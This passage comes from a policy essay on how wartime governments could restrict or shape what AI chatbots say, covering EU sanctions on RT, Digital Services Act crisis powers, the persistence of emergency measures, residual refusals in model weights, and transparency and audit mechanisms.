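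RT's French company sued. The EU's General Court used an expedited procedure and rejected the case on 27 July 2022, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-125/22* (2022) announced. The EU had not derogated from anything, so the judges applied the ordinary test, with an extra step that asks whether a restriction destroys the essence of a right. The Law and Public Policy Center (2022) sets out their reasoning on the first two points:

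1. The ban had a basis in law, and an outlet that the Russian state wholly funded could have foreseen it.
2. It left the essence of free expression intact because it was temporary and reversible. RT France could still do research and interviews, and could broadcast outside the EU.
3. It pursued legitimate aims, which were to protect public order and security in the EU and to help bring the war to an end.
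4. It was proportionate. The judges examined RT France's programmes and found that they consistently supported Russia's account of the invasion. They thought narrower measures, such as a warning banner, would have been less effective.

The court also relied on Article 20 of the Covenant. It interpreted war propaganda to include repeated statements in favour of an ongoing illegal war, especially from a media outlet that the aggressor controls. A single chatbot answer that defended an invasion because a student had asked for the argument would be very different from that.

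Many supporters of a free press disliked the ban. The European Federation of Journalists called it a mistake to fight disinformation with censorship. Ministers had closed whole outlets, including their sports and culture coverage, without a prior hearing or a decision by an independent media regulator. X later made a similar objection to India's orders to block entire accounts. Ó Fathaigh and Voorhoof (2022) wrote in *Case Law, EU* that the reasoning in the ruling raised "serious questions" and that the judges had arguably misapplied human rights law.

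The court's treatment of narrower measures is hard to accept in full. Two years before the ruling, Nassetta and Gross had published an experiment showing that warning labels on Russian state videos reduced the videos' influence when viewers noticed the labels. The judges had a better point about urgency, since ministers had adopted the measure within days of an invasion, but that reason applies less well the longer a ban lasts.

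### Chatbots that cite banned outlets

*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) tested whether chatbots pass on content from Russian state sources. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, published the results in October 2025. Researchers put 15 questions about the war in Ukraine to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, for a total of 300 queries. They used new accounts and connected through the countries concerned.

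About 18% of the answers cited sources that ISD attributed to the Russian state. The share was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for questions with a pro-Russian slant, and 24% for questions that ISD called malicious, which demanded evidence for a fixed opinion. ChatGPT cited the most such sources and Gemini the fewest. Language made little difference.

The 18% also includes citations of official government pages and sites that ISD linked to Russian intelligence, so the chatbots cited banned outlets less often than that. ISD also asked only 15 questions, and a real journalist might ask a "malicious" one, such as a request for a list of Ukrainian war crimes. A ban can fail even if a company tries to follow it. In three languages, ChatGPT cited an RT article that an Azerbaijani site had reposted, and a filter for RT's own address would not have caught it.

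Later tests found similar problems. According to The Insider, in June and August 2026 Reporters Without Borders got ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to summarise articles from sanctioned outlets, with links and verbatim excerpts, and the chatbots did not consistently mention the sanctions. Euronews (2026) describes a study of chatbot answers that drew on a sanctioned Russian group, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The chatbot discussed the subject without disclosing the sanctions in 30.9% of these answers and rejected or debunked false claims in 52%.

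No court appears to have decided whether such answers break the ban. The European Commission (2023), the EU's executive, interprets "operator" as anyone whose commercial or professional activity broadcasts the content or helps to do so. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court* (2026) dealt with private people who showed banned channels on a website funded only by donations. A company that sells chatbot subscriptions is a much clearer case of an operator.

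In a 2022 letter, which The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces, the Commission told search engines to keep RT and Sputnik out of results for users in the EU, including links and short text descriptions. The letter is the best guide to how the Commission might view chatbots, because a chatbot that searches the web and summarises an RT article does something very similar to showing those results. The assessments below are inferences from the regulation and this letter.

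| What the chatbot does | Would the ban apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Finds an RT article, summarises it and links to it | Probably | A search engine may not show even a short description |
| Cites an RT article on another site | Depends on what the company knew | The regulation excuses operators who had no reason to suspect a breach |
| Quotes one sentence from RT to refute it | Probably not | Reporting on an outlet differs from distributing it |
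| Repeats a claim it learned from RT in training, without a source | Probably not | The answer contains no identifiable RT content |

The last case may be the most common, since state media text is already in training data, and the ban would not affect it. A cautious company might also respond to the second case by blocking every site that has ever reposted RT, including some that users need.

ISD asked the Commission to clarify how the sanctions apply to chatbots, but the Commission does not appear to have answered directly. Its guidance of July 2026 says that the ban applies to any means of distribution, including online (European Commission (2026)). This wording is broad enough to include chatbots, but it leaves unclear whether a quotation counts as distribution. National authorities enforce the sanctions, so companies could get different answers in different countries.

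### Crisis decisions under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 36, which Prighter's *Crisis response mechanism* reproduces, lets the Commission require more of them in a crisis. The article defines a crisis as extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. The law's preamble gives armed conflict as an example, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman.

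The procedure has several steps:

1. A board of national regulators recommends action.
2. The Commission adopts a decision and publishes it. It can order a company to assess whether its service contributes significantly to the threat, take measures against this, and report back.
3. The company chooses the measures. The Commission can discuss them with the company and, if it finds them ineffective or disproportionate, require a review.
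4. The required actions may last up to three months. The Commission may extend them by no more than another three.

One measure a company can choose is to display crisis information from public authorities prominently, which would be a labelled notice. The Commission couldn't use Article 36 to dictate demand A word for word, because the company chooses the measure. But the Commission can fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for breaking the Act, so a company may treat its suggestions in these discussions as instructions. The discussions need not be public, and a formal crisis decision could then start to work like demand D.

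*EU*, a statement by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 and others during closed-door negotiations on the Act, called the proposed measures "overly broad". The Commission does not appear to have used the power so far.

Until recently it was unclear whether the crisis mechanism in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) could apply to any chatbot. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that on 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first AI chatbot to be designated. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users in the EU. The extra duties begin in January 2027, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), so a crisis decision could not bind ChatGPT before then. AI answers inside Google Search and Bing, which the Commission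 designated in 2023, probably already count as part of those services.

Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the designation is based on search, while many ChatGPT conversations involve no search. They think the chat function may still count as a related system whose risks OpenAI must assess. If it does not, a crisis decision might apply to an answer about a recent strike drawn from a news site, but not to an answer about the causes of the war drawn from the model's training.

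### The British power of direction

Section 175 of Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 gives ministers a weaker power. The secretary of state can issue a direction to the regulator, Ofcom, if there are reasonable grounds to believe that circumstances threaten public health or safety, or national security. The direction can require Ofcom to give priority to particular goals in its media literacy work for a set period, or to make online services state publicly what they are doing about the threat.

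The second kind of direction makes a company issue a message, but the message is its own account of its actions. The section does not let a minister order a company to remove an answer or insert an official figure. It is much milder than the 2003 power to make broadcasters carry an announcement. Ofcom said in November 2024 that chatbots able to search more than one website count as search services under the Act, so these directions could apply to many popular chatbots.

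Section 175 could still influence what a chatbot tells its users. A company that must announce within days how it is handling false reports about a war will want a measure to report, and extra refusals are quick to add. Publication at least lets outsiders see that the government intervened, which a private request would not.

### Demands A and B under the test

The table shows how the three conditions would apply to both demands in a European country at war. Its entries are inferences, since no European court appears to have ruled on an order about a chatbot's answers.

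| Condition | A: refuse questions about strike locations | B: official figure in a banner | B: official figure as the model's own answer, others left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set by law | Met if the rule is public and precise | Met if the rule is public | Met only if the government publishes the order |
| Legitimate aim | National security | Doubtful for a casualty figure | Very doubtful |
| Necessary and proportionate | Only for recent, exact and unpublished locations | Uncertain | Almost certainly not |
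| Under a derogation | A broader rule might pass for a time | Probably passes | Probably still fails |

The *Spycatcher* ruling is a serious obstacle to demand A. Once newspapers have reported a strike location, the government would struggle to show why a chatbot may not repeat it. Ukraine's practice also suggests that a short delay can be enough. In spring 2022, officials and media organisations there agreed to wait three hours before publishing the aftermath of strikes on civilian sites and 12 hours for military ones. A government that wanted an indefinite ban would have to explain why it needed a longer restriction than a country under daily bombardment did.

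A derogation would help the government most in the first weeks. Judges might then accept a rule that made a chatbot refuse every question about strikes in a besieged region, because engineers had no time to build anything more precise. They should be less willing to accept the same rule six months later.

Demand B raises a different problem. National security may justify a ministry in keeping its own count of the dead secret, since an enemy could use that count to judge how badly it has weakened a unit. This is a much weaker reason to suppress the news agency's count of 3,100, which the enemy can also read. In Novaya Gazeta and Others v. Russia (2025), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia for punishing people who had contradicted the official account of the war.

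In Europe, the user's right to receive information may be a better argument against demand B than the company's right not to speak. The European Court of Human Rights has not ruled out a right to stay silent, but it has said far less about compelled speech than American judges have. The Covenant and the Convention would therefore give users clearer protection against the part of the order that hides other figures than they would give the company against having to carry the ministry's figure under the ministry's name.

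Legal challenges to these measures take time. A complainant normally has to go through the national courts before applying to the Strasbourg court, whose YouTube ruling came five years after Turkey had lifted the block. The EU's General Court ruled on RT France's case in under five months, but by then the original ban had only four days left to run and the Council had already extended it.

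## Why emergency measures outlast the emergency

The EU's ban on RT and Sputnik was due to end on 31 July 2022, and it still applies more than four years later. Many emergency measures start with an end date, but governments often renew them or make them permanent. Some older measures have no end date. A chatbot can also keep following a rule after the law behind it has expired.

### Renewal every year

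According to the journalist Becky Little, a US Senate committee found in 1973 that four outdated national emergencies were still in force, including one President Franklin Roosevelt had declared over the banks in 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended all four. *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, by the watchdog group POGO, describes the Act's three safeguards. An emergency expires after a year unless the president renews it, and Congress can end it at any time and must consider doing so every six months.

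President Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran on 14 November 1979, after Iranian militants seized the US embassy in Tehran. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but presidents have renewed the emergency every year since. In the latest renewal, the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026), dated 3 November, President Trump says that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and that the two countries are still carrying out their agreements of January 1981. He does not mention the war that the United States fought with Iran this year. In 2019 the emergency served largely as a legal basis for settling who owned the former Shah's assets, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Congress could have met that real need with an ordinary law.

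The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026, of which at least 47 and possibly as many as 53 were still in force on that date. In August Trump declared another, over the security of the electricity grid, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Declares a National Emergency* (2026). Emergencies under the main sanctions law have lasted nearly nine years on average, according to The Conference Board's *National Emergencies*. Since an emergency expires after a year unless the president renews it, one of that length is renewed about eight times.

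Congress lost its strongest check on emergencies in 1983, when the Supreme Court ruled that it could not end them by a vote that did not need the president's signature. The 1976 Act had allowed such votes, as Diamond (2026) explains in *One Emergency After Another*. Congress now has to pass a law, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. The six-monthly check is also weak, because the text in the House Manual requires each house only to "meet to consider a vote". Until 2023, Congress had never tried to end an emergency under the sanctions law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*.

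Congress often agrees with these sanctions and has repeatedly told presidents to impose them, so a long emergency isn't always an abuse. But renewal requires very little of a president. Diamond points out that in January 2026 Trump extended his emergency over energy supplies for a year without further explanation.

### Temporary laws that become permanent

Northern Ireland's parliament passed the Special Powers Act in April 1922, during the violence that followed the partition of Ireland. The Act was meant to last one year. Parliament renewed it annually until 1928, then for five years, and in 1933 made it permanent. It remained law until 1973. Regulations under the Act let ministers ban newspapers. The historian Laura Donohue argued in *Regulating Northern Ireland* (1998) that the government first used the Act to restore order and, after violence had fallen, to suppress republican politics.

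Israel has partly followed the same pattern with foreign broadcasters. In April 2024, during the war in Gaza, it passed a temporary law that let the government close foreign outlets it considered a threat to security, and in May it closed Al Jazeera's operations in the country. The law was due to last a few months. The Knesset extended it several times, and in December 2025 it kept the law in force until the end of 2027 and removed the requirement for a state of emergency.

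### Regulations that nobody repeals

A government can keep an emergency rule without a vote if the rule never expires. The 1945 regulations behind Israel's military censorship have no end date. Britain issued them partly to fight Jewish underground groups, and Jewish lawyers in Palestine condemned them at the time. Israel took them over with the rest of British law in 1948. In 1951 the Knesset resolved that they were incompatible with a democratic state and asked a committee to draft a repeal. Later laws replaced some of the regulations, but the Knesset never repealed the censorship rules.

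### Orders prepared in secret

American presidents since Eisenhower have kept draft orders, called presidential emergency action documents, ready to sign in a catastrophe. No president has published one. Government records show that early versions provided for detaining people considered dangerous and censoring the news. Records of the George W. Bush administration, released in 2022, suggest that at least one draft dealt with the takeover powers in section 706 of the Communications Act.

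In 1958 Eisenhower secretly chose private citizens to run emergency agencies if there were a nuclear attack, including Theodore Koop, a CBS executive who had worked under Byron Price during the war, to run censorship. Officials kept a standby censorship plan into the 1970s, about 25 years after Truman closed Price's office. Congress can't easily review a power if it doesn't know there is a plan to use it.

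A government could make similar preparations with an AI company, though this is an inference and no such plan is known. The company could build a filter for demand A in peacetime and leave it switched off. In a war, the filter would take effect within minutes, while a new one would take days to build. After the war, the company would probably switch the filter off but keep it.

### Emergencies and democratic decline

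*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 to test whether states of emergency are associated with democratic decline. It found that democracies were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This increase is relative, so if, hypothetically, four in 100 democracies would otherwise start to decline in a given year, seven in 100 would under an emergency.

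The finding does not prove that the emergencies caused the decline. A war or an attempted coup can lead to both, and a leader who already intends to weaken the courts and the press may declare an emergency as a first step. In an earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), Lührmann and Rooney compared emergencies to a fever because they may be a symptom of a sick democracy and may also make it worse. That version put the increase at 59% for the same number of countries and the same years, so the estimate depends on how researchers do the analysis.

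Other research has linked emergencies to democratic decline without settling the cause. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* summarises a study of South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey, which found that emergencies accelerated the decline. Five cases can show how this happens, but they are too few to show how often. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in a University of Chicago law journal, considers emergency powers as one route from terrorism to democratic decline, but tentatively concludes that the growth of the state's repressive apparatus and the effect of terrorism on politics matter more.

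Government control over chatbots could help emergency measures outlast the emergency. Voters deciding whether an emergency should continue may ask a chatbot whether the danger has passed. If the government controls the answer, it also influences the debate about whether it should keep that control.

### Whether an expiry date leads to a review

A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature or government renews it. Supporters hope that it will force a proper review, but case studies show mixed results.

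After the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire in December 2005. In March 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. One of the other two was section 215, which the National Security Agency used to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Congress extended section 215 several times while most of the public knew nothing of the programme. Edward Snowden, a former contractor, revealed it in 2013. When section 215 next came up for renewal, in June 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection, and in March 2020 it let the section lapse. The expiry dates led Congress to review the power seriously only after people knew what the government was doing with it, so an expiry date on a secret order to a chatbot company would probably achieve little.

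Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 limited its temporary powers in two ways. Members of Parliament voted every six months on whether to continue the powers, but they could only accept or reject them as a whole. These votes changed little. In September 2020, MPs kept the powers by 330 votes to 24 after a short debate. The Act also had a two-year limit, which ended most of the temporary powers in March 2022.

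When the US law on export controls lapsed in 2001, President Bush declared an emergency to keep its regulations in force. Congress passed a permanent replacement in 2018, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic's models this year. Trump still renewed the 2001 emergency in August 2025.

Some members of Congress want to stop presidents from renewing emergencies on their own. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Article One Act* (2026), a bill drafted in June, an emergency would end unless Congress passed a resolution approving its renewal. A president would probably veto the bill, as Trump did in 2019 with two resolutions to end his border emergency.

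### Controls that did end

The US Office of Censorship closed within months of Japan's surrender because its director wanted to close it and the war was clearly over. Some later controls have also ended, for different reasons.

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law, and the military command announced that it would control all media. About two and a half hours later, all 190 members present in the National Assembly voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn. South Korea's constitution requires the president to end martial law when a majority of the Assembly asks for it, a power similar to one the US Congress had until 1983.

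Ireland's broadcasting ban ended much more slowly. From 1971 the government restricted what the public broadcaster, RTÉ, could air from the Irish Republican Army, and later from the political party Sinn Féin. After 1976 each order could last no more than a year, but ministers kept renewing the ban until January 1994, when Michael D. Higgins let it lapse as the Northern Ireland peace process advanced. The annual deadline did not end the ban for 17 years, but it allowed one minister to end it by not renewing it.

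In April 2023 Congress passed and President Biden signed a law to end the national emergency over COVID-19. The U.S. Code's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies* reproduces the law. Biden had already planned to end the emergency a month later, so Congress did not have to overcome a president who wanted to keep it.

### How a rule survives in a model

When press censorship ends, an editor can publish a strike location the next morning. An AI company may have put the same rule in several places, and the end of the law doesn't remove it from any of them. Refusals trained into the weights will continue until someone retrains the model.

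The refusals can be fairly easy to remove, because the model usually still has the knowledge they conceal. Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to remove them, but such retraining may be less complete than it looks. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager and colleagues (2025) searched for topics that models would not discuss, including in a smaller model that Perplexity had retrained in the same way. The uncompressed version of that model answered normally, but a version compressed to save memory again refused in line with the Chinese government's position.

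Downloaded copies are harder to reach, because the company can't make anyone install a corrected version.

A later model can also learn the rule by training on the earlier model's answers. The small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 largely did not inherit its restriction, but a company's next model would be much more likely to inherit one if it were trained on wartime conversations, since many of those examples would be refusals to discuss the war.

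The rule may also survive in the company's habits. During Ireland's broadcasting ban, RTÉ refused to air Larry O'Toole, a Sinn Féin member, even when he was speaking for striking bakery workers. In 1993 the Irish Supreme Court held that the ban did not require this. An AI company could form a similar habit through its tests. If its checklist for new models counts a refusal to discuss strikes as the correct answer, engineers will keep training models to refuse until someone changes the checklist.

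### Demand A after the war

Suppose the hypothetical war lasts 14 months. The company adds demand A to the system prompt and search software on the first day, and to a filter a week later. In the third month, it trains the refusals into its model. In the sixth month, it publishes the weights of a smaller model with the same training. In the tenth, it releases a new model that learned partly from the wartime model's answers. It also starts removing strike reports from the text it collects for future pre-training. Then the war ends and the order lapses.

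| Where the rule is | What the company has to do | What might remain |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Delete the instruction from every product | Copies in prompts that business customers wrote |
| Search software | Delete the list of sites to skip | Pages that have since gone offline |
| Filter | Switch it off and delete its keywords and examples | The same keywords in other filters |
| Wartime model | Train the refusals out, or repeat post-training without them | Refusals in some languages or compressed versions |
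| New model | Remove wartime refusals from its training examples and repeat post-training | Refusals worded so vaguely that a search misses them |
| Text for future models | Put the strike reports back before the next pre-training | A gap in any model already trained without them |
| Published weights | Release a corrected version and describe the old restriction | Copies that nobody updates |
| Company rules | Rewrite the test questions and the instructions to raters | Staff who still avoid the subject |

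Most of these steps would take about as long as adding the rule did, though the company can switch off a filter at once. The work would be much easier if, during the war, the company had labeled every instruction, keyword and training example with the number of the order that required it, and had kept a copy of the model from before the order. Restoring that copy would remove the refusals at once, but it would also lose every improvement made since.

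The company also needs to know when the war is over. A ceasefire may not hold, and the government could argue that strike locations would still help an enemy preparing to attack again. An order that lasts "until the conflict ends" would let officials decide when that is, and the Planet restrictions show how long an open-ended request can last. A fixed end date, after which the government would have to issue a new order and give its reasons, would be easier to check.

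People will still ask about strikes after the fighting ends. The woman whose parents live near the port may need to know which streets were hit so that she can claim for repairs or avoid unexploded munitions. By then, the military reason for refusing to tell her would be gone.

### Testing that the restriction has gone

Comparing a model's answers from before and after an emergency order is difficult because nobody could ask about the war's missile strikes before the war began. Testers can get around this by giving the model a published newspaper report of a strike and asking where the missile landed. A refusal then can't be due to missing information. Asking the same question about reports from an unrelated war shows how cautious the model is in general. If the company has kept the model from before the order, testers can run the "before" test at any time.

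The figures below are invented and assume 2,000 reports from each war.

| Version tested | Refused, this war | Refused, unrelated war | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the order | 6% | 5% | 1 point |
| During the war | 91% | 9% | 82 points |
| After the company deletes the prompt and filter | 38% | 8% | 30 points |
| After it repeats post-training | 8% | 6% | 2 points |

An announcement that the company has "lifted" the rule would not be enough, as the third row shows. Most of the refusals are gone, but a 30-point gap remains, and it must come from somewhere other than the prompt and filter, most likely the weights. In the last row, the gap is one point larger than before the order. The margin of error on that change is about two points, so any remaining effect is probably no more than three points.

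With only 400 reports from each war, the margin of error would be about five points, and the testers could not rule out a remaining effect of nearly six. A company could therefore "find no difference" by running a small test. The testers should decide in advance how large a remaining effect they would accept, for example five points, and pass the model only if the whole range within the margin of error is below that.

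They should also repeat the test in every major language and on compressed versions of the model, and count deflections and vague answers as well as refusals. The questions should include some that the rule blocked by mistake, such as where V-2 rockets hit London in 1944. To check for missing training text, they should separately ask the model about well-documented strikes without giving it a report or web search. If it answers these questions worse than similar ones about the unrelated war, the company may have left the reports out of its training text.

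Even a large test can miss a narrow restriction. If the company had added training examples about one naval base, 2,000 general reports might include only two or three about it, too few to affect the result. The testers would know to ask about that base if they could see the labels on the company's training examples.

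## Disclosure, refusal and outside checks

Tests can show that a chatbot's answers have changed, but outsiders need records from the government or the company to learn who asked for the change. In 2026 the Oversight Board sent freedom-of-information requests to 16 agencies in five countries. Asare-Kyei (2026), a member of the Board, reports in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* that none of them supplied the information. Meta created and funds the Board but had no part in this research.

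### Replies from 16 agencies

The Board asked whether each agency had contacted AI companies to do any of four things:

- Obtain users' prompts (the text they type) or aggregate data about them.
- Obtain the model's answers to users.
- Have a model produce, or not produce, specific information.
- Have a model reflect or promote opinions, or avoid particular perspectives or factual claims.

The last two would cover demands A and B. The Board picked countries that have workable freedom-of-information procedures and whose governments appear in social media companies' reports on official requests.

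| Reply | Agencies |
|---|---|
| No such information, or no relevant policy | All six in Brazil, the one in Germany, three of the four in India, and Britain's Home Office and Ofcom |
| Too costly to answer, then silence when the Board narrowed its request | Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| No policy, and would neither confirm nor deny the rest, citing national security and criminal investigations | London's Metropolitan Police |
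| Refused on grounds of commercial confidence and trade secrets, and again on appeal | India's Election Commission |
| No formal reply | South Africa's communications department |

The twelve agencies in the first row may well have nothing to disclose, but an official who telephones a company may leave no document to request. The Election Commission's reply most strongly suggests that a file exists, because it cited trade secrets as a reason for withholding, but it does not prove this. The list also includes no defence ministry or armed force, and in a war demand A would most likely come from one of those.

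### What the companies publish

AI companies report much more about requests for users' data than about requests to change answers. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 "content requests" in the first half of 2026, which are demands for the text of users' chats, not requests to restrict content. Including requests for account details and emergency requests, OpenAI reported a total of 794, up from 309 in the previous six months. Anthropic reported 22 demands for user data in the second half of 2025 and none in the first half.

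Neither company's transparency page gives a worldwide count of government requests to restrict answers, although OpenAI's portal for officials has a "Content Removal" path for them. EU law requires some reporting, and in its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* OpenAI says it received no orders that year. That figure covers only binding orders from authorities in EU member states, so it would exclude informal requests, such as a phone call from a French official, and orders from governments outside the EU, such as India's.

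Google and Meta have more practice at reporting government requests, from search and social media. Google reports figures on removal requests every six months and says governments often target political content and criticism of government, sometimes on grounds of defamation, privacy or even copyright. *Government Requests to Remove Content from Google*, by Maynard, who used to write the report's section on Greater China, lists the military among the requesters and national security among the stated reasons. Officials can name Bard, the chatbot now called Gemini, as one of the products concerned in a 2024 copy of Google's request form, *Government authorities requesting content removal*. Meta reports separately on content it restricts after complaints that the content breaks local law.

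These formats don't transfer easily to chatbots. In a typical entry in Google's report, an Australian regulator asked Google to remove nine web addresses from search results, and Google removed all nine in Australia. A chatbot has no such fixed items to remove, so a useful report would have to describe the rule the government asked for.

A company's own rules can also hide a state request. The Oversight Board notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek all tell users not to break local law. If a wartime law forbids asking about strike locations, asking also breaks the company's terms, so the company could record a refusal as ordinary enforcement of those terms. The Board has already asked Meta to keep a separate count of government requests that cite Meta's own rules.

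### How OpenAI handles requests to restrict content

OpenAI's (2025) policy for officials requires a government that wants content removed or restricted to send a written request from an official email address that explains the legal basis and identifies the content unambiguously. OpenAI then decides how much to remove after considering its own terms, the legal basis and the effect on users' human rights.

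The policy protects a user's chats more strongly than the answers everyone receives. American police need a warrant or its equivalent to read a user's conversations, but officials need no court order to ask OpenAI to restrict its models' answers, though OpenAI may refuse. OpenAI promises to tell users before it hands over their data, except when the law forbids it or in exceptional cases such as emergencies. If a secrecy order prevents notice, it tells them once the order expires. OpenAI does not promise to tell users about restrictions on answers, but reserves the right to do so.

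Of the hypothetical demands, the policy works best against demand D, because an employee who gets the call can ask for a written request with a legal basis. Demand A might have a legal basis, but it covers answers that don't exist yet, and the policy is written for cases where officials can point to particular content. Under demand B, the company would have to add a statement, and the section on restrictions has no procedure for that.

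### Rules for the model and orders from the state

Companies also write rules for the model itself. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes Claude's constitution, a document whose principles the company uses in training to make Claude "helpful, honest, and harmless". Anthropic wants the model to use judgement instead of memorising banned topics.

An order to state the ministry's figure of 1,200 dead as fact would conflict with honesty. Anthropic's constitution for the model could not settle the conflict, because Anthropic writes the document and trains the model, and a government can give Anthropic orders. The company could amend the constitution, and readers could then compare the two versions. It could also leave the text alone and put the figure in the system prompt, but the published document would then no longer describe the product. Training might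 slow such a change, since a model trained to name its sources could keep attributing the figure to the ministry until engineers retrained it.

The company could also refuse, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. Noble and McSherry's *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (EFF, 2026) called the Pentagon's response to that refusal unlawful, but the two courts that have since ruled on it disagreed. A company's rules give its staff a reason to resist a request, but once the request becomes an order, the company has to be willing to accept the consequences of resisting.

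In its principles for national security work, OpenAI says it is "not the right institution to oversee government use of AI" and looks to democratic institutions to do so. That is reasonable for military uses, which a parliament can investigate. It is less reassuring when a ministry is shaping what the company's models tell the public, because the company may be the only party outside government that knows about it.

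A government could also use a chatbot to find people who ask forbidden questions. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) summarises a Global Network Initiative discussion of demands for AI users' data and for restrictions on AI content. One topic was searches that use a prompt to identify the person who typed it. In an American child-safety case, the government identified a ChatGPT user from prompts that a suspect had shared with an undercover officer. Shreya Tewari of the Global Network Initiative thought that request was properly limited but saw a risk of misuse without safeguards. A wartime ministry might request the names of everyone who had asked about missiles near the port, including a woman who asked because her parents live there.

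Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital-rights group, told the same meeting that a government's access depends on what the company keeps. This makes outside checks harder to design, because a complete record of refused questions would help an auditor but also give the state a list of suspects.

### Notices and published system prompts

The Oversight Board wants companies to tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has blocked or influenced an answer, and to name the country and the restriction. Meta has done something similar on its social networks since 2024, telling users when it removes a post because of a government request. A chatbot's notice might read, "A government order limits what this service may say about military losses." The notice would show users that something had been left out and prompt them to look elsewhere.

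The model shouldn't write the notice, because its explanations of its own refusals are unreliable. The company's software could display one whenever a filter blocks an answer. If the rule is trained into the model's weights, however, no program records why the model refused, so the company would have to show a general notice in every conversation about the war. The state could also forbid the notice, as Israel forbids news outlets to say that the censor has changed a story.

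Anthropic (2026) directs readers of its transparency page to documentation that includes system prompts. If a company published the prompt it actually used, readers could see the simplest version of demand B, a one-line instruction to treat the official figure as established. They would not see filters, search lists, post-training or prompts written by business customers. An official who knew the prompt was public would ask the company to put the rule somewhere else. A new filter takes days and post-training takes weeks, so a secret rule would at least take longer to introduce.

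### Logs and the security objection

Officials have a good reason not to want their requests published immediately. Suppose a ministry asks the company to block questions about a fuel depot an hour after a missile lands there. Publishing the request would confirm the hit and give the enemy the address, and publishing the blocked words would show people how to get around the filter. This objection is strong for the place names in demand A but weak for demand B, because the ministry wants everyone to know its figure, and for demand D, because criticism of the war isn't a military secret.

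Delayed disclosure answers much of the objection, and American national security requests offer a precedent. Anthropic reports the ones it receives once a year, after a one-year delay and in ranges. For 2024 it gave the range as 0–99, which doesn't show whether it received any at all. A log of requests to change answers could be more informative if different details came out at different times:

| What the company publishes | When | Reason for the timing |
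|---|---|---|
| That an order covers a subject, such as strike locations | The same day | Users can already see the refusals |
| The number of requests and which ministries sent them | Monthly | A count does not identify a target |
| The text of requests about casualty figures or criticism | Within a month | They contain no locations |
| Place names and keyword lists | After a year | An enemy could use them sooner |

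Outsiders would need to be able to check that the company had not rewritten its log during the delay. The company could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each entry the day it was written. This short code doesn't reveal the text but would stop matching if anyone changed a word. The company could also give sealed copies to an independent archive. According to Google, Lumen, a Harvard research project, already holds millions of takedown requests that companies have shared voluntarily.

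A log would still miss unrecorded telephone calls, and a government could keep delaying its release. A fixed release date would make further delays harder, just as an expiry date makes it harder to prolong the order itself. The log also would not help a user who needs an answer immediately, which is why the same-day notice matters.

A standing public statement could alert readers to government pressure even under a secrecy order. Cloudflare (2026), an internet infrastructure company, publishes a dated list of things it has never done at the request of law enforcement or another third party, including weakening its encryption. An AI company could similarly declare that it has never made its model state an official figure as fact on a government's instructions. If the company removed that line, readers could infer that it was no longer true. A government might order the company to keep the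 line, but American courts would probably find an order to lie harder to accept than an order to stay silent. The method can give only one warning, because once the line is gone, readers can't learn about later orders from it.

### Outside testers and judges

Testers can ask a model matched questions about both sides of a war without a ministry's permission, and the answers can reveal unequal treatment that nobody has disclosed. They need to connect from inside the country at war, since a company may apply a censorship rule only there, as X did with India's blocking orders. That might make the testers subject to the same censorship laws. A company that recognised their accounts could also give them better answers than it gives the public. *The Accountability Paradox* (2025) argues that limits on access to platform data hinder outside audits. Testers who write their own questions need less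 access, but they can't see what real users ask or how often the rule affects them.

An independent body also has to pay for the tests and publish the results. The Oversight Board has experience of this work, and in October 2026 it published an open letter on the subject, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right*. It relies on Meta's money, which is a weakness when it tests Meta's rivals. It also has no formal way to influence those companies' policies, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*.

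The Global Network Initiative advises companies to judge government demands by the human-rights criteria that courts use, including legality and necessity. A company applying them would also be thinking about its contracts and licences. Requiring a judge to approve each order before it takes effect would make the decision more independent, and could narrow demand A to recent, unpublished locations before the first refusal. But if the hearing were secret, the judge might hear only the government's side unless someone represented the users. Judges also tend to defer to the military early in a war. Demand D would never reach a court, because the official asks for nothing that requires approval.

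### Rival providers and open-weight models

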